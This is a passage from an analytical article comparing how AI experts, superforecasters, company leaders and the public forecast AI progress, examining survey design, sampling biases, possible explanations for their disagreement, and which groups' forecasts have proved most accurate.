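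These experts thought it more likely than the public did that AI would destroy many jobs, which seems to contradict Pew's experts. But they also thought it more likely than not that AI would create many jobs (16, compared with −31 for the public). Someone who expects both could reasonably tell Pew that the total number of jobs will not fall.

Members of the public who thought the scenarios more likely were hardly any more positive or negative about them. The correlation between the two ratings was 0.04, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Among experts, the correlation was 0.39, so those who thought the scenarios more likely tended to be somewhat more positive about them.

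### How much risk counts

Brauner and colleagues also estimated how strongly perceived risk and benefit were related to each group's overall view of AI. They treated each participant's ratings as a measure of that person's general attitude, then used linear regression, which finds the combination of risk and benefit that best predicts value. The results were approximately:

- experts: value = −0.10 + 0.62 × benefit − 0.20 × risk;
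- public: value = 0.70 × benefit − 0.36 × risk.

Experts weighted benefit about 3.2 times as heavily as risk (0.623 ÷ 0.195), while the public weighted it 1.95 times as heavily. Both groups gave benefit similar weight, so the ratios differ mainly because the public gave risk more weight. *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future* (Petrova, 2026) reports that the published article also found a ratio of about three to one for experts.

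These weights describe differences between people and don't show how any one person reasons. A participant may rate AI as risky and useless because they already dislike it, rather than the other way around. In the public sample, risk and benefit ratings were strongly negatively correlated (−0.64), which makes their separate effects harder to estimate.

The preprint's main statistical test of the difference is also weaker than it seems. The researchers combined the two samples and added a term for being an expert. This tests whether the groups value AI differently when they see the same risk and benefit. It doesn't test whether they weigh risk differently, which would require a term that lets the effect of risk vary between the groups. Experts may well give risk less weight, but the exact ratios are uncertain, especially because the researchers recruited a small expert sample through their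 own networks and by email.

The data are also from early 2023. Petrova writes that citizens had "high expectations" of existential threats, which makes the public sound more apocalyptic than the preprint's figures do. Citizens thought it more likely than not that humans would lose control of AI, but their average rating for AI destroying humanity was on the unlikely side.

### Why LEAP's public is more hopeful than Pew's

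LEAP found a much smaller gap than Pew did. In its eighth wave, in spring 2026, 57.5 percent of experts and 42.0 percent of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, the Forecasting Research Institute reports. Superforecasters were the most hopeful, at 69.8 percent. LEAP's experts were about as positive as Pew's, at 56 percent, but its public was 25 percentage points more positive than Pew's.

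The two surveys were almost two years apart, but Pew's trend data show no sign that Americans warmed to AI in that time. The answer options could matter more. If LEAP's respondents could not choose "equally positive and negative" or "not sure", some people who would have chosen those in Pew's survey may have said "somewhat positive". But excluding everyone who gave those two answers from Pew's sample would raise the positive share from 17 to 42 percent only if they made up about 60 percent of the sample.

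In another survey, Pew asked 5,023 adults in June 2025 about the same four human abilities that LEAP later asked about (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025, *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*). The table compares three of them.

| Answer | Pew public | Pew public without "not sure" | LEAP public | LEAP experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People will get better at solving problems | 29% | 35% | 48.6% | 72.7% |
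| People will get better at making difficult decisions | 19% | 24% | 36.9% | 58.3% |
| People will get worse at forming meaningful relationships | 50% | 63% | 66.7% | 68.4% |

Removing the "not sure" answers brings Pew's figure on relationships close to LEAP's, but closes less than a third of the gap on solving problems and making decisions. The remaining gap is probably due to who took part. LEAP's public participants were unusually engaged, which weighting by age or education cannot correct, and they had also been making forecasts about AI for months.

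Pew recruited its respondents randomly, so its survey is the better guide to how the American public feels. LEAP's comparison may better reflect the gap between experts and laypeople who have spent time thinking about AI. The two groups also agree on one important harm. About two-thirds of each expect AI to make people worse at forming relationships.

### Soon or late, good or bad

A person can expect general AI soon or late and think it will be good or bad, which makes four combinations. Group averages can't show how many people hold each combination, and Pew and LEAP asked about the effects of AI as a whole rather than of general AI. Still, the averages give some idea of which views each group tends to hold.

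The heads of AI companies are the most visible people who expect general AI soon. They presumably think it will do good on balance, since they are trying to build it, though some also warn of its dangers. The superforecasters also expect rapid progress in programming, but they put general AI near the middle of the century. Their view is closer to that of LEAP's typical expert, who expects general AI late and thinks AI's effects will be positive.

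Much of the American public seems to expect AI to progress slowly and do little good. LEAP's public respondents expected AI's programming ability to grow much more slowly than experts did, and Pew found few people who expected AI to have a positive effect on the country. But LEAP and Pew surveyed different samples, and many of Pew's respondents expected a mixture of good and bad or had no firm view.

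The German public's average answers come closest to the view that advanced AI will arrive soon and be bad, since they rated an AI more intelligent than humans as fairly likely within ten years and disliked the idea. Some experts share this view. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2023 that general AI might be 20 years away or less, and he left Google that year to speak freely about its dangers. Hinton and someone who expects AI to do slow, lasting damage to jobs could both tell Pew that they are more concerned than excited, but they would disagree about how soon action is needed.

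## Why do their expectations differ?

Part of the difference between the dates the public and experts predict comes from how researchers worded their questions and whom they asked. The rest may come from what people know, what they watch, how they judge difficulty or what they stand to gain, but researchers have tested only a few of these explanations.

### Tasks or occupations

In the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), AI researchers gave a 50 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which covers every task, by 2047. They gave the same chance of full automation of labor, which covers every occupation, by 2116. The dates are 69 years apart, even though occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should also be able to do every occupation.

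Different people answered the two questions (1,714 for HLMI and 774 for full automation), but the survey team assigned the questions at random, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods. The two groups should therefore have had similar knowledge, careers and hopes, so the gap must come almost entirely from the questions.

Grace and colleagues point out that the questions differed in more than their definitions. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question on full automation, respondents gave dates for automating the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then of an occupation they chose as likely to be among the last automated. Having just thought about the hardest job to automate, they may well have given a late date for all jobs.

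Respondents also estimated how much of the progress towards human-level performance in their own area had happened since they started working in it. If that pace continued, the median respondent's area would reach human level in 19 years. That is much closer to the 24 years respondents gave for HLMI than to the 93 they gave for full automation.

People who cite the survey usually choose the earlier date. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, checked 20 articles that cited the 2023 results and found seven that reported either milestone. Six gave only HLMI, and one gave both HLMI and full automation. When Adamczewski pooled the answers to both questions with equal weight and used medians instead of averages, the 50 percent year was 2073. A writer could therefore report 2047, 2073 or 2116 as the view of AI researchers in 2023. These dates are 8, 34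 and 77 years later than 2039, the date Walsh's readers gave.

Although wording can shift forecasts by 69 years, it doesn't explain the 22-year gap between readers and specialists in Walsh's survey, because both groups answered the same question. GovAI's 35-year gap between the public and researchers is less reliable, because the two groups answered questions that used different definitions.

Even identical wording may affect laypeople more than specialists. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates estimated the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI. Their answers differed almost a millionfold depending on the question's format, and were much lower when it included the odds of other rare events as examples. AI researchers might be less easily swayed because they work with numbers, though nobody has shown this for forecasts of general AI.

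### Asking for a year or for a probability

AI Impacts also randomly assigned respondents to one of two question formats. It asked half of them in which years the probability of reaching a milestone would hit given levels, and the other half how likely the milestone was to be reached by given years.

The raw answers on HLMI, which Adamczewski lists, depended heavily on how the question was asked. Respondents who gave years put a 50 percent chance 20 years away, at the median. Those who gave probabilities put the chance within 20 years at a median of only 30 percent, and their median reached 50 percent at 40 years. A journalist who had only one group's answers would have reported either 2043 or 2063, depending on the group.

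The effect was just as clear for a single occupation. Respondents who gave probabilities put the median chance that machines could replace retail salespeople by 2043 at 50 percent. Only about 15 percent of those who gave years chose a date that late. AI Impacts found the same pattern in 2016, 2022 and 2023, when forecasts were always later if respondents gave probabilities for fixed years.

Adamczewski notes that a purist might call expert opinion on these questions "undefined or unstable" rather than divided. That description fits the dates for general AI. Between 2016 and 2023, researchers moved their forecast for HLMI 14 years earlier but moved their forecasts for 15 of the 18 specific tasks included in both surveys later, so they cannot have derived the general date from the specific ones.

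Comparisons of the public with experts should use surveys that give both groups the same question in the same form, as Walsh and LEAP did. Otherwise, a difference of 20 years between two surveys could come from the answer format alone.

### Who took part

Walsh's readers had chosen to read about AI, so they may already have believed that it was advancing quickly. His specialists were also an unusual sample. According to AI Impacts, some of the AI researchers among them had presented papers at a 2011 conference, shortly before neural networks began to outperform older methods in image recognition. Researchers trained in the older methods may have been slower to expect general AI, though many had presumably followed the change.

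This kind of selection cannot explain all the early dates. GovAI's 2,000 American respondents did not find its survey through an article on AI, yet they expected general AI even sooner than Walsh's readers did.

LEAP's public group has the opposite background. The Forecasting Research Institute first invited about 2,600 people who had worked hard on its earlier projects, some of which lasted several weeks. It found them through CloudResearch Connect, a website that recruits people for research. Murphy and colleagues explain that the institute then recruited more Republicans over 50 and more people whose education ended with high school. It also weighted the answers by age, sex, race, income, education and party, but weighting cannot correct for the participants' unusual engagement.

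Unlike most pollsters, LEAP also shows its participants recent data on each question and pays them partly for accuracy, using a formula that means they earn the most, on average, when they report what they really believe. Both practices probably discourage dramatic answers. But the data can mislead. LEAP told respondents that AI assisted with 2 percent of American working hours, while a later version of the same research implied about 4.1 percent. The public's median forecast of 10 percent by 2030 might have been higher if respondents had seen the newer figure.

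The expert samples are also biased, but the measured biases look small. Women answered the 2023 ESPAI at about two-thirds of the overall rate. People with undergraduate degrees from Asian universities were also less likely to answer, and they tend to expect HLMI sooner, so AI Impacts thinks a representative survey would have produced a slightly earlier date. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, which should have limited self-selection by people with strong views about AI risk.

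### The dispute over LEAP's three scenarios

In one of LEAP's first questions, the institute described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030 and asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each as the best match for what had happened. The average expert answered 23 percent for rapid progress, which the institute originally reported as a 23 percent chance of that scenario.

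*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that a share of votes is not a probability. For example, an election forecaster who expects a candidate to win 55 percent of the vote may be 90 percent sure the candidate will win.

The same belief can also produce several answers to LEAP's question. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 20 percent chance of rapid progress. She expects 80 percent of panelists to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10 percent to choose it if it doesn't. The average share she should expect is

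0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 10 = 24 percent.

But the most likely single result is 10 percent, and if she misreads the question as asking for her own probability, she will answer 20 percent.

The institute had corrected the wording of its report by 2 December 2025, but it could not adjust the results because nobody knows how many respondents misread the question.

The original criticism in the post was that even the slow scenario described a great deal of progress. In that scenario, AI could handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. Household robots could make coffee and load a dishwasher in some modern homes, though slowly and with occasional help. According to the post, Metaculus forecasters did not expect a reliable, general household robot until mid-2032. Respondents who expected less progress than the slow scenario had no lower option, and reading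 it may have raised their idea of what counts as slow.

A LEAP co-author, speaking unofficially, replied in the comments that "best matching" covers any outcome slower than the slow scenario. Some respondents had even thought the slow scenario had already happened. The co-author agreed, however, that the report should have included the words "best matching" when it gave the results. The reply explains how a careful respondent could answer, but not whether the scenarios influenced people. To measure that, LEAP would need to give a random half of the panel a different set of scenarios, much as AI Impacts did with tasks and occupations.

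The dispute casts more doubt on the 23 percent figure than on the evidence that experts and the public have different expectations. Both groups read the same scenarios, and the public also expected slower progress than experts did on questions without scenarios, such as the share of rideshare trips in driverless cars.

### Knowledge and use of current systems

Experts may expect something different from the public because they know more about AI. A 2012 paper by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala concluded that experts' predictions about AI were indistinguishable from those of non-experts, but Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced that conclusion to a mistake in building and interpreting a spreadsheet, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The question remains open, because the mistake does not prove that expertise makes a difference.

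In GovAI's 2018 survey, computer science and engineering graduates expected general AI slightly later than other Americans did, as AI specialists did at the time. This is only weak evidence that knowledge about AI helps explain the difference, because a degree is a poor measure of that knowledge. Some of the graduates may have been civil engineers who finished their degrees in the 1980s.

LEAP's superforecasters expect faster progress in programming than its experts do, which is evidence against the idea that technical knowledge explains the differences in expectations. The superforecasters may have made up for a lack of expertise by studying. In LEAP's first three waves, the median superforecaster spent 90 minutes on each survey, compared with 44 minutes for the median expert and 29 minutes for the median member of the public.

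If differences in effort explain the gap, careful members of the public might answer more like experts. Murphy and colleagues tested this indirectly by comparing people who had forecast accurately in other studies with people who had not. Neither group systematically expected more AI progress than the other. Carelessness and poor comprehension therefore probably do not explain why LEAP's public expects slower progress, though people who forecast well on other topics may not know what current AI systems can do.

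Using AI does not seem to be enough to make people forecast earlier dates. More Americans now use chatbots, but the members of the public surveyed by LEAP have hardly changed their view of how important AI will be by 2040. Perhaps people who use a chatbot for recipes and emails notice less of its progress than people who give it difficult work. None of these surveys compared the dates given by light and heavy users, which would have been an easy way to check this.

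Researchers' closer view of progress does not determine when they expect HLMI. In 2023, 60 percent of ESPAI's respondents said progress in their area had been faster in the second half of their time in it. In 2016, 67 percent said so, yet the forecast for HLMI was 14 years later than in 2023. In all three surveys from 2016 to 2023, researchers with first degrees from Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those with first degrees from North America. Both groups publish at the same conferences, so a difference in technical knowledge is unlikely to be the main reason.

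In 2023, 55 percent of the researchers surveyed said that people's concerns about future risks from AI were due "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" to misunderstandings of AI research. This figure reflects the researchers' opinions and doesn't measure what the public knows.

### Moravec's paradox

In the 1980s, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults at checkers or intelligence tests more easily than they could match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. This became known as Moravec's paradox. He argued that human perception and movement had improved over hundreds of millions of years of evolution, so people don't notice how difficult they are, while abstract reasoning is much newer and feels like hard work.

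People who judge how hard a task is for machines by how hard it is for themselves would expect useful humanoids too early, because they would think that a machine able to pass a law exam could easily learn to fold towels. They might also overestimate how long machines will take to master demanding office work. Some of the evidence fits this explanation well. Americans seem more hopeful than analysts about household robots, while LEAP's public respondents expect slower progress in programming than experts do.

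Other answers fit poorly with the idea that people judge how hard a job is for machines by how hard it is for humans. In Walsh's survey, 30 percent of readers thought civil engineers were at risk of automation within two decades, compared with 6 percent of the specialists. For technical writers, the figures were 54 and 31 percent. Readers who judged by human difficulty should have been especially reluctant to list engineers, even if they listed more occupations overall. Most adults find driving easy, yet the American public expects driverless cars to spread more slowly than experts do. Many Swedes also seem to doubt that machines will master manual work.

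AI researchers expect AI to manage some physical tasks sooner than others. In 2023, they thought it more likely than not that AI would be able to fold laundry within ten years, but they expected installing the wiring in a house to take longer. Electricians have to work in cramped spaces that differ from one building to the next, so one would expect people who know about the problem of transfer to make this distinction.

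None of the surveys compared here tested whether Moravec's paradox explains the timing gap. A simple test would be to ask members of the public and roboticists how hard each of a set of tasks is for a person and when a machine will be able to do it. If the public's predicted dates matched how hard the tasks are for people more closely than the roboticists' dates did, that would support the explanation.

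### Films and staged demonstrations

Most people have seen far more robots on screen than in person. In films, an actor or animator often supplies the robot's movements, so the robot appears to balance, handle objects and hold a conversation without difficulty. Company videos can also mislead, because they may not show that someone was controlling the robot remotely or that earlier attempts failed.

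This plausibly makes humanoids seem closer than they are, but it explains changing views of general AI less convincingly. Films have featured intelligent robots since long before 2017. Demonstration videos have become more common since then, which should have led the public to expect earlier dates, but in the newest surveys the public gives later dates than experts do.

The surveys of timing do not compare people by what they have watched, so there is no direct evidence of whether it affects their expectations. Live Science told readers about hidden operators before asking whether they would let a humanoid do their chores. But it told all of them, so there was no comparison group to show whether the information changed their answers. Telling only a randomly chosen half would have provided one.

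### One's own job

Americans expect robots to start taking jobs, but not their own. Similarly, AI researchers in the 2023 ESPAI expected their own occupation to become automatable later than truck driving and retail sales.

Researchers may expect their own work to be automated later than other jobs out of self-flattery, or because they know the awkward parts of their own work and see only the routine parts of other people's. Research may also be harder to automate than retail sales. The tendency isn't fixed, since between 2016 and 2023 researchers moved their forecast for their own occupation earlier and their forecasts for truck drivers, surgeons and retail salespeople later.

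People who see their own job as an exception to automation would probably expect machines to take longer to do *every* job. This would cause a gap between the public and experts only if one group did it more than the other, and no survey has measured that. Researchers could ask nurses and software engineers about both occupations, then compare each group's answers about its own job with the other group's answers about that job.

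### Careers and money

Experts may have reasons to say that general AI is near. Saying so makes their research seem important and their companies valuable, and people who work on AI safety may attract more support if the danger looks close. Academics also have a reason to be cautious, since a failed prediction can embarrass them. The leaders of AI companies give earlier dates than any expert panel. Their financial interests could explain this, but so could their access to unreleased systems.

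The available checks show little sign of this effect among experts as a whole. Staff at leading AI labs made up 18 percent of the people LEAP invited but only 8 percent of those who responded. Murphy and colleagues increased the weight of lab staff's answers to 16 percent of the total. They also reduced the weight of respondents with ties to effective altruism, a movement many of whose members work on risks from AI, from 28 to 12 percent. Neither change substantially affected the results.

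Paying people for accuracy should discourage exaggeration too, although a payment that depends on what happens by 2027 gives them little reason to be careful about 2050. In response to the suspicion that it designs ESPAI to please its funders, AI Impacts says it has little incentive to do so because money for such surveys has been easy to find. AI Impacts is defending its own work, but the survey assigns questions at random and its data are published, which makes deliberate bias harder to hide.

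Financial interest also fails to explain the older results. In 2017, specialists' forecasts were about two decades later than the public's, but financial interest should have made them earlier. It could have become more important since then, as investment in AI grew. However, LEAP's economists and policy specialists, who have little to gain from selling AI, give much the same forecasts as its industry professionals.

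### The certainty trough

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie proposed the "certainty trough" after studying how people judged the accuracy of nuclear missiles. The engineers who produced the guidance systems knew the systems' weaknesses, and people who were hostile to the missile programme or far removed from it also had doubts. Those in between, who supported the technology but did not produce the knowledge behind it, were the least uncertain, so they form the trough on a graph of uncertainty against distance from the work.

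For AI, this would suggest that keen readers, investors and managers are surer about the future than the researchers who build the systems. Walsh's results seem to fit. The readers gave general AI a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2026 and a 90 percent chance by 2060, a gap of 34 years. The gap was 74 years for AI researchers (2035 to 2109) and 85 years for roboticists (2033 to 2118).

Much of that difference disappears once distance is taken into account, because people are usually less precise about events they think are further away. Measured from 2017, the readers' 90 percent date was 4.8 times as far off as their 10 percent date (43 years against 9). The ratio was similar for AI researchers, at 5.1 (92 against 18), and higher for roboticists, at 6.3 (101 against 16). The specialists' 90 percent dates are also rough, since the last options in Walsh's survey were "after 2100" and "never".

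Walsh did not survey a group with little interest in AI, so his results could not show the far side of MacKenzie's trough. LEAP allows a better test because participants report their own uncertainty on many questions. About half of the total variation in its experts' forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty, and half came from disagreement between experts. If MacKenzie's idea applies to AI, enthusiasts who follow the field without working in it should be less uncertain than LEAP's experts.

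Even if they are, the trough would explain people's confidence rather than the dates they choose, since a person can be very sure that general AI is 100 years away.

### Earlier in 2017, later in 2026

The public expected general AI earlier than experts did in 2017, but later in 2026. A cause that always pushes the public's forecasts in the same direction cannot explain this reversal unless its strength or some other factor changed. The table shows how each proposed cause fits the two results and how it has been tested.

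| Proposed cause | Public earlier in 2017–18 | Public later in 2026 | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different wording | Could explain GovAI's gap, but not Walsh's | Does not explain LEAP's gap | Random assignment, among AI researchers only |
| Who took part | Could explain part of Walsh's gap | Could explain part of it | Weighting for known differences |
| Knowledge of current systems | Yes, if specialists saw the limits | Yes, if specialists saw the gains | Comparisons between groups, no experiment |
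| Films and demonstrations | Yes | No | No direct test |
| Moravec's paradox | No | Yes, for office work and programming | No direct test |
| Exempting one's own job | Unclear | Unclear | Seen in both groups, never compared |
| Careers and money | No | Possibly | Reweighting lab staff changed little |
| Certainty trough | Possibly, for keen readers | Unclear | Walsh's ranges, which are inconclusive |

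Knowledge of current systems is the most promising single explanation because it could have made specialists more cautious than the public in 2017 and more optimistic by 2026. In 2017, specialists knew how often AI systems failed outside narrow tasks, while newspaper readers mostly heard about their successes. By 2026, specialists had watched the systems improve at tasks that few other people give them.

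Changes in the questions probably exaggerated the reversal. Walsh and GovAI asked about general AI as a whole, whereas LEAP's comparisons mostly use questions about particular measures, shown with recent data. The public might still give an early date for general AI if asked without being shown data. Repeating GovAI's 2018 question word for word with a new sample of Americans would show how much the public's expectations have changed.

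LEAP's surveys show the gap between experts and the public widening. Among experts who answered both times, the share whose most likely outcome for AI by 2040 was a "technology of the century", comparable to electricity, rose from 38 to 53 percent in nine months, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. But most repeat participants changed their forecasts little. About 74 percent stayed within one level of their earlier answer on the ten-level scale, while 15 percent moved up and 11 percent moved down by more than that. The panel began only in 2025, when its experts already expected faster progress than the public, so its data don't cover whatever had reversed the order since 2017.

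## Whose forecasts have been closer to the truth so far?

Almost every group that has forecast AI software over the past two years underestimated its progress. The public and superforecasters were generally furthest off, AI experts did somewhat better, and the heads of AI companies, if anything, expected progress a little too early. There is much less evidence on robot forecasts, and it is more mixed. In 2016, AI researchers expected robots to fold laundry as well as a shop worker by 2022, but robots still could not do so in early 2026. However, a robot has already run faster than the fastest humans, about two years before those researchers expected it.

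### Decades of early predictions

Over the long record, by contrast, every prediction of human-level AI whose date has passed was too early, at least by a standard as strict as HLMI. Armstrong and Sotala collected many such predictions for their 2012 paper and found that a common answer was 15 to 25 years from the time of writing. A prediction like that made in 1980 meant human-level AI between 1995 and 2005. If people keep predicting the same wait as the decades pass, they are probably not basing it on how much progress there has been.

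Their comparison of experts with other people contained a spreadsheet mistake. Even without the mistake, it would have shown only that the two groups gave similar dates, not which group was more accurate.

The long record is also biased against optimists. A forecast of 2010 has already failed, but a forecast of 2060 can't be scored until then. The failures so far would therefore come from the people who gave the earliest dates even if the forecasts as a whole were sensible. Forecasts that give probabilities are even harder to score. In 2016, AI researchers gave HLMI a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2025. It did not arrive, but they had thought that 90 percent likely, so the result is almost no evidence about their judgment. Narrower forecasts with nearer dates are more useful for judging accuracy.

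### What AI researchers expected in 2016

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2018) reported the first ESPAI, which 352 machine-learning researchers answered in May and June 2016. They gave dates for HLMI and 32 narrow milestones, 20 of which they expected AI to reach within ten years. That period has now ended. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* lists the years in which AI reached some of the milestones. The table compares five of those years with the 2016 median forecasts and adds laundry, whose outcome comes from Epoch AI's review of robot tasks.

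| Milestone | Median forecast in 2016 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Sort lists of numbers much longer than any seen in training | 6.2 years (2022) | 2022 |
| Answer easily searchable factual questions better than an expert | 7.2 years (2023) | 2022 |
| Write Python code for simple algorithms | 8.2 years (2024) | 2021 |
| Write a high-school history essay that would get a high grade | 9.6 years (about the start of 2026) | 2023 |
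| Answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert | 9.8 years (2026) | 2022 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing store employee | 5.6 years (about the start of 2022) | Not by early 2026 |

AI reached the software milestones on time or up to four years early, while robots are at least four years behind the forecast for folding laundry. The best robots fold T-shirts reliably but too slowly to meet the standard. The researchers also expected robots to assemble any LEGO set from its instructions by late 2024. Robots probably missed that date too, since Epoch AI still places furniture assembly at an early research stage.

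The researchers all came from the same two conferences and answered in the same format, so neither the choice of experts nor the wording easily explains why their forecasts were too late for software and too early for laundry. But only 30 to 46 people gave a date for each task in the table, and the result depends on how their forecasts are summarized. Asterisk's forecast dates for these milestones differ from the paper's medians by up to three years. By Asterisk's dates, two of the five software milestones arrived a year later than forecast.

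The researchers' largest mistake may concern mathematics. In the 2023 ESPAI, according to Grace and colleagues, respondents expected AI to solve a long-standing open problem by 2050. The question's examples included the Millennium Prize problems, famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. By the December 2024 round, the median had moved to about 2054, Todd reports. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to one of the prize problems. Mathematicians have not yet validated it, and Todd expects that this could take several years. OpenAI has since claimed solutions to hundreds of other open problems. If even one of these is important enough to count and AI solved it without human help, the 2024 median was nearly three decades too late.

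### LEAP's forecasts against the results

Todd has scored the past 18 months of AI forecasts by group. He joined the LEAP panel in August 2025 and includes his own forecasts in the comparison. The table combines figures from Todd and the Forecasting Research Institute. Todd shows most group medians only in charts, so some rows cover only one group.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
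| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Todd 32%, higher than most of the panel | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (hard) score, end of 2026 | Median expert 14%, Todd 23% | At least 33%, soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (hard) score, end of 2030 | Median expert 33%, top quarter of superforecasters at least 60% | As above |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Public 3 hours, experts 3.4, superforecasters 3.5, Todd 6 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
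| Share of work tasks that AI assists, end of 2025 | Most of the panel 4% | 5.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's figures are mostly correct, but he and the Forecasting Research Institute disagree about LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. The institute says OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent, while Todd puts the best score at the end of 2025 at 53 percent. According to a note beneath the institute's post, the hard set had only 15 problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five. Solving eight would give 53 percent, so the two scores may differ by only three problems. By either account, AI reached the median expert's forecast for 2030 about five years early.

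The note also gives a reason not to overstate the jump. Before GPT-5.2, no model had solved more than one of the 15 problems, but four models together had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 therefore solved only two problems that no earlier model had solved.

LEAP's panel forecast METR's time horizon in April and May 2026, when the survey gave the best model's horizon as about 1.5 hours. Todd says that AI reached 3 hours that April. Both statements can be true if METR published the newer result later. In that case, the panel was forecasting for December something that had already happened. All three groups made nearly the same mistake, so they barely differ in accuracy on this question.

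Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and that experts did better but still underestimated it. The institute's findings mostly support him, since experts usually gave the highest forecasts where the groups differed in its 2025 surveys. Far more experts than members of the public thought AI would master FrontierMath by 2030, and AI was most of the way there by September 2026. The institute had earlier found that both experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three older benchmarks. The ranking doesn't always hold, though, as superforecasters gave the highest median of the three groups on METR's horizon.

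Todd's method also makes forecasts look slower than they were, because a forecast for the end of 2026 can be shown to be too low as soon as AI passes the predicted score, but can't be shown to be too high until the year is over. The one forecast that Todd thinks he may have set too high, $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026, is still unresolved. The outdated figure of 2 percent that LEAP showed its panel may also have contributed to the miss on work tasks.

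Forecasters expected some developments to come later than they did, but Todd judges that most were right to expect no large effect from AI on GDP or employment by now.

### Forecasters who expected general AI by 2030

A survey whose questions all come due on the same date avoids this bias. The AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, ran one around the start of 2025, and 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of that year. Epoch AI scored the answers.

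These respondents were far from a representative sample of experts. Most had found the survey through the AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X. Of the 73 percent who reported some professional or academic experience in AI, four in five had five years or less. Half expected HLMI by 2030, and three-quarters put the chance that it would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, above 10 percent. Their date for HLMI is also hard to interpret, because the organizers describe the question differently. Epoch AI thinks the definition included robotics, whereas AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes HLMI as better than humans at every cognitive task.

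| Measure at the end of 2025 | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
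| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

Epoch AI is a little generous in saying that the forecasters were mostly right about the benchmarks. They were very close on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, but 20 points too low on Cybench. Their error on OSWorld doubled when Epoch AI, after writing its assessment, corrected the result from 66.3 to 72.6 percent.

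Respondents did much worse on revenue. Part of the error came from the survey, which used a starting figure of $4.7 billion based on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024. The true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, which would have brought it to at most $19.2 billion from the correct starting figure, but it grew almost fivefold.

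The respondents also judged whether OpenAI would raise its official ratings of how dangerous its models were. They gave a 60 percent chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65 percent for autonomy, and 30 percent for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. A common way to score such forecasts is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the result, where 1 means that the event happened and lower scores are better:

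(0.4² + 0.35² + 0.7²) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.26.

Someone who answered 50 percent every time would have scored 0.25. Three questions are too few to judge anyone's skill, but the forecasters showed none on these, mainly because they doubted that a chatbot could give a novice meaningful help with such weapons.

On FrontierMath, these enthusiasts did far better than LEAP's panel. They expected AI to score 40 percent by the end of 2025, while most of LEAP's panel, forecasting more than half a year later, seem to have expected less than 32 percent by the end of 2026. But within the AI Digest's own sample, respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 scored no better than those who expected it later, so the enthusiasts' lead over LEAP's panel may not mean that people who think general AI is close understand its progress better. Someone can also predict next year's test results correctly and still be wrong about how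 far those tests are from general AI.

### How early the company leaders were

Todd thinks company leaders have been the most accurate group. His rule of thumb is that what they predict for six months out takes six to 18 months.

A delay of one year can also mean that something takes three times as long as promised, and these two readings have very different implications for longer forecasts. If a leader predicts general AI in four years, a fixed delay would add up to one year, while a proportional delay would add up to eight. Eighteen months of results are not enough to show whether delays are fixed or proportional.

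The leaders also decide when to release their models, which no panel can do, so their success is better evidence that they can predict their companies' next moves than that they can predict the 2030s. Leaders also make many loose statements, so the result can depend on which ones a scorer counts.

Some outsiders did well too. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very fast progress, has been one of the more accurate forecasts. Todd cites an estimate that events have moved at 70 to 90 percent of the pace it predicted. Even this scenario underestimated revenue. It predicted that the largest AI company would have annualized revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

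### A robot that outran the human record

In the 2016 ESPAI, 28 researchers estimated when a two-legged robot would be able to beat the fastest human runners over 5 kilometres through city streets. Their median estimate was 11.8 years, or early 2028. Respondents to the 2023 survey thought AI would more likely than not be able to do this by 2033.

In 2021, Cassie, a two-legged robot from Oregon State University, ran 5 kilometres at a walking pace, taking just over 53 minutes (the5krunner, *Robot runs 5K*, 2021). Only six of the 21 robots finished Beijing's first half-marathon for humanoids in April 2025. The fastest, Tiangong Ultra, took about two hours and 40 minutes, fell once and needed three battery changes, according to ASME's *Walking Before They Run*.

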